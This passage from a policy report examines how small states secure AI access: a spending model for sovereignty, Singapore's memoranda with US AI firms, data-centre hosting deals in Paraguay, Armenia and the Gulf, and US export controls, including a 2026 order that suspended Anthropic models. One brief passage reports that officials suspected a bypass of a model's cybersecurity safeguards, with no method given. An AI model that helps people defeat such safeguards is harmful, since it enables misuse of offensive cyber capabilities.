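A finance ministry still has to decide how much to spend on each kind of protection. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer a mathematical model for that decision. Both work at the consultancy Accenture. They divide AI sovereignty into four pillars:

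- Data (D): ownership and care of the datasets used to train and run systems.
- Compute (C): chips, servers and national cloud services.
- Models (M): control over the models themselves.
- Norms (N): how well systems reflect local languages, values and priorities.

Each pillar has a score between 0 and 1. For data, compute and norms, spending an amount x produces a score of

1 − e^(−a·x)

where a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, so early spending achieves more than later spending. The score for models has an additional term and cannot exceed 1:

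M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C

The term θ·D·C expresses how data and compute complement each other, and θ sets the strength of the effect. Because the formula multiplies D by C, chips add nothing to this term in a country with no usable data. If a equals 1 and the government spends two units of money on compute alone, C reaches 0.86 but D stays at 0, so their product is 0. If it instead spends one unit each on data and compute, both D and C reach 0.63 and their product is 0.40.

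The government gives each pillar a weight and adds the weighted scores to get an overall sovereignty score. It does best by dividing its budget so that the last dollar spent on each funded pillar brings the same gain. A pillar gets nothing if even its first dollar would bring less than that. For a small state with few AI engineers, that could mean spending nothing on a model of its own. Its score for models can still rise through the data and compute term. In practice, this would mean adapting a foreign model on domestic machines.

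The model treats openness to foreign suppliers and partners separately, on a scale from 0 (isolation) to 1 (fully networked). The benefits of openness grow ever more slowly, while the risk grows at a steady rate. The best level is the point at which a little more openness would add as much risk as benefit:

O* = (1 − α)·g / (λ·p) − 1/k

Here α is the weight the government places on sovereignty relative to openness, g and k describe the benefits of openness, p is the cost of exposure, and λ is the government's sensitivity to that cost. If the answer falls below 0, the planner uses 0, and if it rises above 1, the planner uses 1.

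Singh and Sengupta conclude that full isolation and full openness are rarely best. Their formula does not establish this, because it gives an openness of 0 or 1 for many possible values, and they do not estimate g, k, p or λ for any country. The formula also omits the four pillars, which matter a great deal to a small state, so it gives the same result for a country with a good domestic fallback and a country with none. A planner could correct this by making the cost of exposure fall as domestic compute and control over models improve.

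Their practical advice is easier to use than the formula. They apply the model to India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but a smaller government could adopt the same rules. It would match spending on datasets with booked computer time and try to keep its chips busy more than 75% of the time. Its contracts for foreign services would specify where data stay, what the government can monitor and how it can leave.

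### What Singapore's agreements contain

Singapore's government told parliament that it would keep access to a range of models through partnerships with several providers, and it has signed a series of memoranda with American companies. In May 2026, OpenAI committed more than S$300 million (about US$235 million) to the country, according to MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. The agreement consists of an applied AI laboratory, training for local talent, and wider access for citizens, companies and the public sector. The laboratory is OpenAI's first of its kind outside the United States, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI’s first Applied AI Lab outside the US*. OpenAI gains a base in Asia and a government that wants its products widely used.

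Google expanded an earlier partnership with Singapore in the same month. MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) lists the partnership's aims as using AI on social problems, preparing workers, helping companies innovate and creating a secure ecosystem.

Singapore's agreement with Microsoft deals more directly with safety. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026), the two sides will develop ways to test frontier models, including how safely they work in different languages, and look for ways to get access to such models for testing. They signed the agreement on 12 June, the same day as the American order to Anthropic.

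Anthropic signed its own memorandum with Singapore on 14 October 2026. It covers technical exchanges to evaluate the company's models for safety and security, local skills development, and responsible adoption (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*). Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said that nobody really knows what a newly trained model can do. The agreement gives the company experienced testers and gives Singapore's officials a closer look at the models.

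Anthropic also gets closer to a strong market. Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in use of Anthropic's Claude models relative to population, and more than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency use them to write software. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, also led a US$30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026.

Even so, Singapore gets no priority access to Anthropic's unreleased models, as the company's head of policy for the region confirmed at the signing. Koh reports no promise that service will continue if Washington objects. The stated aims of the OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreements do not include continuity of supply either. Larger countries sign similar documents. The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) published in April records its "shared understanding and intent" with Anthropic, which is much weaker than a contract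 to supply a service.

Song and colleagues want governments to sign much firmer agreements, lasting several years, with stable prices, a minimum amount of compute for priority sectors, emergency access, audit rights and clauses against interruption. A company could agree to all of that and still have to stop service if its own government ordered it to. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that contractual safeguards have limits under geopolitical stress. Singapore's agreements spread its risk across four companies, which helps if one of them fails or raises its prices. But all four are American, so the agreements offer little protection against a decision by the American government.

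### Bargaining without a fallback

A buyer with no alternative has little bargaining power, because both sides know that if the supplier raises the price or changes the terms, the buyer must accept or go without. This is the main objection to relying on purchased access, and it applies most strongly to the "taker" countries.

Advocates of buying reply that suppliers need their customers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so cutting off foreign users would hurt them. But they add that the June order showed that a government can override its companies' commercial interests. Suppliers' need for customers is therefore a better safeguard against a cutoff by a company than against one by a supplier state.

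A company's financial incentive to keep serving its customers is weaker for a small state than for the world as a whole. Singapore uses Claude nearly six times as much as its size would predict, making it about as large a market as an average country of 35 million people. Few other small states come near that, and losing any one of them would hardly affect a company's revenue. A regional bloc of buyers, which Song and colleagues recommend, would matter more and could win lower prices or guaranteed capacity.

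A tested fallback would weaken any threat to withdraw access, because the country would be left with worse AI rather than none. To guard against withdrawal by a supplier state, Woodward and Rogoyski also want groups of supplier and dependent states to agree on rules for continued access, with exemptions for emergencies. They write that access now depends mainly on two governments' export offices, companies' terms of service and one-off deals between states.

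## The case for hosting foreign data centres

AI companies are short of electricity and of sites where they can start quickly, and some small states can offer both. Such a state can let foreigners bring chips and capital, charge them for power and land, and ask for a share of the computing capacity. Small countries once competed for banks by keeping taxes low. According to GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*, countries in the Caribbean, Central America and Southeast Asia are starting to compete for data centres in much the same way.

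### What a host can ask for

The clearest benefit is income from electricity that has no better buyer. Iceland has no cable to carry power abroad, so for decades it has exported its surplus by using it to smelt aluminium. Data centres let it export the surplus as computation. They also draw large amounts of power day and night, which spreads the fixed cost of the grid over more units, and their developers may pay for lines and substations that others later use. Other customers benefit only if the tariff also covers any new plants and lines that the data centres make necessary.

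A host can also ask for computing time. If Armenia could use a tenth of the 6,144 chips at its new data centre in Hrazdan, it would get about 5.4 million GPU-hours a year, close to what the Swiss team used for the final training run of Apertus. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would be worth about $11 million a year.

Host states also hope for protection, since a supplier state whose companies own billions of dollars of equipment in a small country has a reason to care what happens there. Washington encourages such projects. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations told GZERO Media that the US government hopes countries that build on American AI will become embedded in American standards and commerce.

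A host's bargaining strength comes largely from how quickly it can approve a project. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. They estimated that a one-year delay in the United States would cost the owner more than $500 million, or over 5% of the project's value. They conclude that a government that can deliver faster approvals has room to ask for clean energy, grid investment or tax commitments in return.

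### Paraguay: a contract for 286 megawatts

Paraguay's surplus power comes from existing dams, and the government has had trouble deciding what to charge for it. In February 2026 it decreed special tariffs for AI data centres and green hydrogen. A former technical manager of ANDE, the state electricity company, warned of hidden subsidies, and ANDE's union held protests across the country, according to MercoPress' *Paraguay courts AI data centers and green hydrogen with discounted power rates* (2026). The decrees were no longer in force by the end of the year.

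ANDE instead signed a contract on 22 October 2026 to supply up to 286 megawatts for 15 years to Kuntur, a company linked to the Paraguayan developer Araico. *¿Es beneficioso para la ANDE?* (Bogarín, 2026) reports that Kuntur will pay an average of $56.39 per megawatt-hour at first and $48.91 once it connects to the high-voltage grid. The price will rise by at least 2.5% a year. At that minimum, $48.91 would become about $69 in the fifteenth year, almost no increase in real terms if inflation runs at a similar rate.

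The plans are much larger than the contract. Araico wants to build a 1.3-gigawatt campus called Iguazu AI City for $12 billion, with partners and investors that include an American government development bank, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe построит 106-МВт ЦОД в Парагвае совместно с Araico* (2026). Crusoe, an American company that also builds data centres for OpenAI in Texas, plans to start computing there in mid-2027 and to expand to 106 megawatts, then to about 208. Construction has begun, but the only part due in 2026 was a six-megawatt first stage planned for December, according to Bogarín's *Araico pagaría a la ANDE US$ 45 MWh* (2026). That stage is less than half of one per cent of the campus's planned capacity.

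ANDE could not power the whole campus today. Its president, Miguel Báez, says it has requests for 6,000 megawatts and only 750 available, including Kuntur's 286 (Bogarín (2026), *ANDE crea por resolución tarifa para centros de IA y fija requisitos*). When buyers want eight times what a seller has, the seller can usually raise the price. ANDE's engineers therefore asked for a sealed-bid auction. They calculated that selling 700 megawatts at $60 per megawatt-hour would bring in $98 million more a year (Bogarín (2026), *Ingenieros de la ANDE piden concurso para dar energía*). That figure implies a comparison price of about $44, which is lower than Kuntur agreed to pay. At $60 instead of the signed price, Kuntur's 286 megawatts would bring in about $28 million more a year.

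Báez expects the project to bring ANDE about $10 million a month at full operation (González 2026, *ANDE recibiría unos US$ 10 millones mensuales*). The estimate is right if Kuntur uses all its power all the time, and it comes to roughly $18 a year per Paraguayan. Fabián Cáceres, another former technical manager of ANDE, thinks the price looks better than the one in the February decrees, but adds that nobody outside knows whether other companies had a chance to bid (Bogarín 2026, *ANDE-Araico*). Axel Benítez Ayala, an electricity-sector analyst, objects that Cáceres relied on ANDE's own account and compared the price with what cryptocurrency miners pay (ABC Color 2026, *Contrato ANDE-Araico sigue sin publicarse y ya recibe críticas técnicas*). ANDE can interrupt the miners' supply when homes need the power, so it should charge them less. ANDE had still not published the contract at the end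 of October, and Paraguayans cannot settle the argument until it does.

Paraguay has a second project with Taiwan, which has no other diplomatic ally in South America. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to split the cost of an AI centre equally (The Rio Times, 2026), and Taiwan will provide $200 million. *Taiwan Backs Paraguay's AI Data Center Push* (Ammachchi) reports that the centre is due to open with 10 megawatts by the end of 2027 and eventually to use a full gigawatt. Paraguay's government is also considering a power plant that would burn Argentine gas, which suggests that the country's power surplus is smaller than the announced projects would need. *Paraguay, entre vender energía y exportar capacidad de cómputo* (Chamorro, 2026) also points to rising demand at home and the limits of the electricity system.

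### Armenia: 15 megawatts running, 300 promised

Armenia, with about three million people, has less power to offer but has moved faster. In November 2025 Firebird, an American cloud company, obtained a US licence to bring Nvidia's chips into the country for a 100-megawatt site, backed by an initial $500 million, according to ArmenianBD's *AI Startup Firebird Gets US Approval to Use Nvidia Chips* (2025). In February 2026, during a visit by Vice President Vance, Firebird and the US government announced an expansion to $4 billion and about 50,000 chips. The companies said Armenia would have one of the five largest clusters in the world, though OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running about twice as many chips by then.

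Firebird opened the Hrazdan site in mid-2026, after just over six months of work. The site has 6,144 chips and 15 megawatts of power, according to The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region’s biggest AI factory*. *Armenia as a Global AI Hub*, from Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry, gives 18 megawatts, possibly because it counts cooling. Firebird now aims for 300 megawatts and more than 70,000 chips by the end of 2027.

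It is not clear who would use so much computing in the Caucasus. The first named customer is Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine. Nvidia plans to invest in Firebird, which buys its chips from Nvidia, and critics of similar deals call this circular financing. Nvidia's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia* promises computing for Armenian start-ups, universities and public institutions but does not mention a reserved share. Without one, Armenians would have no priority over other customers. Epress.am reported while the project was being prepared that nobody had consulted the people of Hrazdan or held public hearings, and that a municipal spokesperson had said of Firebird, "I'm sure they know what they are doing."

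### Iceland: smaller and already working

Iceland has attracted less attention than Paraguay or Armenia but has been hosting for much longer. According to ServerNews, two of Crusoe's seven cloud regions are in Iceland, where its partner is the Nordic data-centre company atNorth. In 2025 Crusoe announced an expansion to 57 megawatts at one atNorth site. That is nearly four times what Firebird has running in Armenia, which has about eight times Iceland's population.

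Iceland also shows why interruptible contracts matter. When reservoirs ran low in December 2021, the national power company, Landsvirkjun, cut supplies to some industrial customers, including data centres, and turned away new cryptocurrency miners. A host that can interrupt supply can sell its surplus in wet years without leaving homes short in dry ones. Operators of AI data centres dislike such terms because their chips are too expensive to leave idle. Paraguay's would-be investors have asked for the opposite. X8Cloud, for example, wants a dedicated tariff and contracts of 30 to 50 years, according to The Asunción Times' *AI Data Centre Paraguay Project Becomes Country’s Biggest-Ever Foreign Investment*.

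### The bargain in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates, a borderline small state, has struck the largest bargain of any country its size. It had money and energy but could not buy enough advanced chips without American licences, and Washington worried that the chips or their computing power would end up in China. G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the deals, therefore reduced its Chinese ties first. By early 2024 it had said it was removing Huawei equipment, and its investment fund had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

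When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus there that would grow to five gigawatts. G42 would build it and American companies would operate much of it. OpenAI and its partners planned a one-gigawatt section, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres in the country. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, align their security rules more closely with American ones, and prevent the diversion of American technology. The two governments have published outlines of these terms, not the full agreements, so outsiders cannot tell exactly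 which dealings with Chinese companies they rule out.

The licences that followed were more cautious. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Three months later, Firebird received a licence for 41,000 GB300s for Armenia (bne IntelliNews, *US firm Firebird to expand AI supercomputing hub in Armenia*, 2026). Armenia has only three million people, yet Firebird could import more of these chips than G42, the Emirates' national champion, probably because Firebird is American. If so, the fastest way for a small state to get chips is to host an American company's data centre, which leaves ownership abroad.

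### Jobs, taxes and the landlord's share

Data centres employ many people during construction but only a small staff of technicians, guards and operators afterwards. When Trinidad and Tobago, with 1.5 million people, signed agreements with American companies in 2026, the announcement promised more than 5,000 jobs, according to GZERO Media. Critics immediately asked what the country was getting for its electricity and water. Such a promise means little until a contract separates construction jobs from permanent ones. Supporters can answer that a small, rich country such as Iceland is short of workers, so an industry that earns foreign currency with few of them suits it well. This argument is weaker in Paraguay, where the same power could run factories. The February tariffs there drew criticism partly because other, job-creating industries paid much more.

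The evidence from Phillips-Robins and colleagues makes tax concessions hard to justify. In their model, the usual American state incentives are worth about $338 million to the owner of a 100-megawatt data centre over its life, which is a large sum for a treasury but only a little over 3% of the project's value. Most of the capital goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, so they advise governments not to spend public money on tax cuts or cheap energy. The ten countries they study include Finland and the Emirates but no newcomer like Paraguay or Armenia, which may have to offer a concession to make up for its lack of a track record. A concession that expires after a few years would do this at a lower cost than one written into a 30-year contract.

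The price of power matters more to the host than to the operator. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it is full. At Paraguay's price, its electricity, excluding cooling, would cost about $3.6 million a month, less than 2% of that revenue. Much of the rest pays for the chips, so a host could not simply claim it as profit, but there is room for a higher tariff. GZERO Media's warning that small countries could become landlords of the machines is fair, and Paraguay currently charges little.

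Other electricity users can also lose. *Paraguay se enchufa a la carrera de la IA* (Ruiz Diaz, 2026) reports that rates in Virginia, Illinois and Ohio rose by 12% to 16% in a year. Data centres were not the only cause, but the increases are a reason to make them pay for the lines and plants they require. ANDE's new tariff class for AI centres sets technical and financial requirements. It also charges in dollars, which protects ANDE if Paraguay's currency falls.

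### Data centres in a war

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that one accident cannot stop them all, but the strikes significantly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates (Moho Amer, *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). A bank or ministry that had followed the usual advice and kept copies in two zones could have lost both. Amazon warned customers to expect a long recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

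Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain count against the idea that hosting makes a country safer. Both countries had American data centres and American forces, and Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet, but this did not deter Iran. Analysts quoted in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) see the attacks as the sign of a new kind of war, in which AI's strategic role makes data centres worth hitting. American interests in the Gulf may still have brought the two countries more help than they would otherwise have had, but hosts should also expect their data centres to attract attacks.

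The Emirates can bear the risk better than most. They had been the fastest of the ten countries in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' study, taking about 22 months from approval to running chips. If the war delayed projects there by a year and a half, the country would fall from first place to fourth, still ahead of France, Germany and Britain. Heyes (2026), in *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale*, is less confident and thinks instability can outweigh the cheap fuel that makes up for the Gulf's heat. Bahrain, with about 1.6 million people, has fewer sites to spread the risk across. Armenia has one site, and it fought Azerbaijan on their border as recently as 2022.

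## Can a supplier state cut off access?

A supplier state, one whose firms and laws control frontier models or leading chips, can cut off foreign users without notice. The United States did so in June 2026, when an order about Anthropic's two best models led to their withdrawal worldwide. The outage lasted less than three weeks, and commentators disagree about whether it was a one-off mistake or the first of many. Two other American measures, from 2025 and November 2026, help show which view is more likely to be right.

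### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the best-known account of this kind of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that networks concentrate as they grow. For example, a bank that wants to send payment messages joins the system most other banks already use, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. After some decades, most of the traffic runs through a few hubs, although nobody planned it. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the company that runs it, and the laws and officials needed to use that authority.

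Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a hub. In the "chokepoint effect", the state denies others access to it. In the "panopticon effect", named after a prison design in which one guard could watch every cell, the state watches what passes through it. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks, has been used in both ways. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions that the US had pressed for. It suspended some of them again in 2018, when the US reimposed sanctions despite EU opposition.

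In AI, Nvidia's chips, the three big American clouds and a few developers' models are hubs of the same kind. The United States also has a legal tool suited to them in export control, which requires a government license to supply a good, software or service to foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, applies it to advanced chips anywhere in the world if they were made with American technology. Other states hold other hubs. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the American position in AI to China's hold on magnets and Iran's on the Strait of Hormuz (Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*).

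The use of AI is easier to monitor than the use of most goods, because the provider of a rented model receives every request. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. This is a safety measure, but SWIFT also kept its records for an ordinary business purpose before the US Treasury asked for them.

Farrell and Newman also expect a state that exploits its hub too often to give everyone else a reason to find a way around it. How small states respond to a cutoff is therefore part of the evidence about how often a supplier state can use one without losing its leverage.

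### The three tiers of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that sorted countries into three tiers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares them to first class, coach and no ticket. Eighteen close allies could import advanced chips without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could import almost none. Every other country was in the middle tier and could import at most about 50,000 advanced GPUs unless it obtained a special licence, according to Euronews. Small orders, such as those from universities and hospitals, were exempt (Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU*).

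A quota of 50,000 chips is high for most small states, nearly five times the number in Switzerland's Alps supercomputer. MERICS, a German research institute, thought the quotas were too generous to matter much in the short run, but they would have constrained countries hosting large data centers. Firebird's plans for Armenia would have exceeded the quota, and the Emirates later discussed importing ten times as many chips every year. For comparison, Microsoft reportedly bought 485,000 Nvidia chips of a single generation in 2024.

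Only five small states were in the top tier: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway, all named in The Baltic Times' *Latvia joins Baltic concerns over US decision to restrict AI chip exports*. Singapore, Switzerland, Iceland and Israel were in the middle. So were 17 of the EU's 27 members, including all those that had joined since 2004, as Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025), in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, point out. The ten-million line divides the EU's members like this:

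| EU members | Top tier, no limit | Middle tier, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Small states | Denmark, Finland, Ireland | Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Slovakia, Slovenia |
| Larger states | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | Czechia, Greece, Poland, Portugal, Romania |

Three of the 15 small members made the top tier, compared with seven of the 12 larger ones. NATO membership did not decide a state's tier. Ireland, which is outside NATO, could import freely, while Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, members since 2004, could not.

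The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of harm to the three countries' AI industries. For example, according to MERICS, a cloud company with customers in Austria could be tempted to build in Germany, where it would need no permit. *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports that people in the field also worried about how the restrictions would affect plans to train models on Europe's shared supercomputers. Two EU commissioners, Virkkunen and Šefčovič, argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and said they looked forward to talking to the next administration. The think tank CEPA told that administration to keep the rule only if it moved Poland and the Baltic states up a tier, because they followed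 American strategy closely.

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the new administration's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the framework (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The small states got what they wanted, but it is hard to say how much their protests mattered, because Nvidia and other American companies had asked for the same thing much more forcefully. The framework remained in the regulations for another 18 months, during which it was unclear which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

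### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this included foreigners in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The directive was probably this broad because US export law generally treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

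The legal form matters as much as the content. The 2025 framework was a published regulation, with months between announcement and compliance. The June order was a letter to one company that cited national security authorities and, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the concern. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. (The 2025 framework had listed the weights of some models too, but nobody ever enforced that part.)

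Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could do the same things without it. Froman reports two rival explanations. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission, and the other is that the order continued a dispute over the limits Anthropic had tried to put on the Pentagon's use of its models. A foreign government trying to predict the next order would need to know which account is right, because a safety concern could arise with any powerful model, while the government can avoid the effects of a quarrel with one company by using another company's models.

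Anthropic could not tell quickly which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept running, but businesses and government agencies in allied countries lost the two best ones without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, without any contractual remedy. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the ban on Fable 5 (Fortune (2026)). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers had access again on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had used the time to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the restoration.

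The interruption lasted about 19 days. Cloud providers commonly promise 99.9% availability in their contracts, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year. A hospital or tax office that relied on Fable 5 alone would have had about fifty years' worth of allowed downtime at once. One that could switch to an older Claude model would mainly have noticed a drop in quality.

The order applied only to foreigners but also harmed Americans, which may be the main reason it was short-lived. Foreigners may not have that protection next time, because every American developer now has a reason to build a system that can tell foreign users from domestic ones. The approved list of 26 June was already a step towards sorting users. With such a system, a government could bar foreigners for months while American customers carried on as usual.

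### The November 2026 chip rule

The third measure is still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security filed it on 16 November 2026, the day President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies at once and lets the public comment afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027.

One part of the American export rules applies worldwide. A supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. On Nvidia's published figures, that is about 760 H100 chips. Linked data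 centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. Recommendation systems like those of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

This closed a gap that the bureau had left open. In 2009 and again in 2014, it advised that providing computing power through a cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia, and authorities in Singapore and the United States are now investigating it. Morrison Foerster points out that the bureau also makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements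 of this kind were legal. Companies that relied on the old advice may be less protected than they seemed to be.

The rule also requires any supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says carry a higher than normal risk of diversion (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Singapore is the only small state of the five, but the commerce secretary can add other countries. Chips for companies with an American parent need no licence as long as the exporter files reports.

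*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result as a two-tier market. A Singaporean cloud company that wants new chips has to apply and wait, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google can expand next door. Local companies' existing chips keep working, but a data centre that already provides Chinese customers with more than the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. Armenia's experience suggested that a small state gets chips fastest by hosting an American company, and the United States has now written a version of that preference into law for five countries.

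The rule also gives Washington more information, because data centres in Singapore will have to trace their customers' direct and indirect owners, and exporters who use the American exemption have to report what they ship. The bureau has warned that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. A government with few other sources of chips therefore has a strong reason to enforce American policy on companies in its territory.

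The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on Singapore. A licence requirement can amount to a ban unless officials approve most applications quickly.

### What small states said and changed

Small states have responded politely. The Baltic ministers said they were concerned and ready to work with Washington. Hours after the November announcement, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access" with the Americans. They also said Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to get round other countries' export controls. The next day the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said people should look at the whole relationship with the United States and "not just one part of it, at one point in time" (Ng (2026), in *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access'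 for legitimate businesses*). Singapore's sharpest public criticism was on a separate matter, with its home affairs ministry complaining that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its own investigations into chip servers, despite repeated requests.

A government may be polite because it is not very worried, or because it is worried and doesn't want to annoy its supplier. Outsiders can't tell which from statements like these.

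After the June shutdown, Singapore kept its policy of having several American partners, and in October it added Anthropic itself. Roy Ka-Wei Lee's *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (The Straits Times, 2026) had argued for a more thorough approach, in which important public systems would work with interchangeable models. A small local or open model would answer routine questions, a frontier model would handle complex cases, and human officers would make sensitive decisions, so losing one model would slow a service down without stopping it. The article also argued that Singapore should treat regional models such as SEA-LION as public goods. Much of this needs better software design and little extra compute, so even a very small state could copy it.

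Graylin and Rosenwasser see a larger shift away from American AI. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was coincidence. That is plausible for the advertising, but the models must have been in development well before June. Singapore's use of Alibaba's Qwen, which they cite as an example of a country looking for alternatives, began in 2025, also before the order. The order probably helped to sell products that already existed. It will not be clear whether it changed what governments buy until the next round of contracts.

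### Brief exception or precedent

The United States backed down quickly both times. The tiers never took effect, and Fable 5 was available again before most governments could have signed a contract with another supplier. Cutting off foreigners also runs against stated American policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement of the November rule that it was committed to the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. James Lewis of CEPA considers the June order a blunder. He thinks officials exaggerated the risk and panicked, and that other countries had similarly powerful hacking tools anyway. If he is right, Washington may be less likely to issue another such order.

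Lewis predicts more false alarms, because the American debate about AI is anxious and could turn to panic again. Froman is pessimistic because the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so a government worried about a model has to improvise with export controls. Restoring access did not change that. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the administration extended its restrictions to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, which makes it hard to explain what happened in June as a feud with one company.

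Two facts favour the second view. The three measures came within 22 months, from two administrations of different parties that agree on little else in technology policy. Notice has also generally become shorter, from about four months for the tiers to none in June and three days in November. Reversing that trend would take a new law, or at least a published procedure.

None of these measures targeted a small state, so the critics are less convincing when they imply that the United States has turned AI into a weapon against its friends. The tiers and the November rule were aimed at China, and the June order was aimed at one developer's models. The effects on small states were incidental. The closest case to deliberate pressure is the deal in which the Emirates limited their ties with China in return for chips, but the Emirates negotiated that deal.

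Small states have more reason to ask for advance notice and clear rules than for a diplomatic assurance that Washington will never punish a friend. The assurance would not have helped in June, because Washington was not trying to punish anyone. Advance notice would have helped, as would the published criteria and exemptions that Woodward and Rogoyski want. Anthropic also asked for clearer rules. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

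### What satellite navigation suggests about assurances

Allies have faced this choice before with satellite navigation. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and civilians everywhere use it for free. For most of the 1990s the military deliberately blurred the civilian signal, so receivers could be wrong by up to 100 metres. The United States then gave assurances about as strong as a supplier state can give. President Clinton promised continuous free service in 1996, and Congress put the promise into law. Clinton ended the blurring in May 2000, and in 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to blur the signal.

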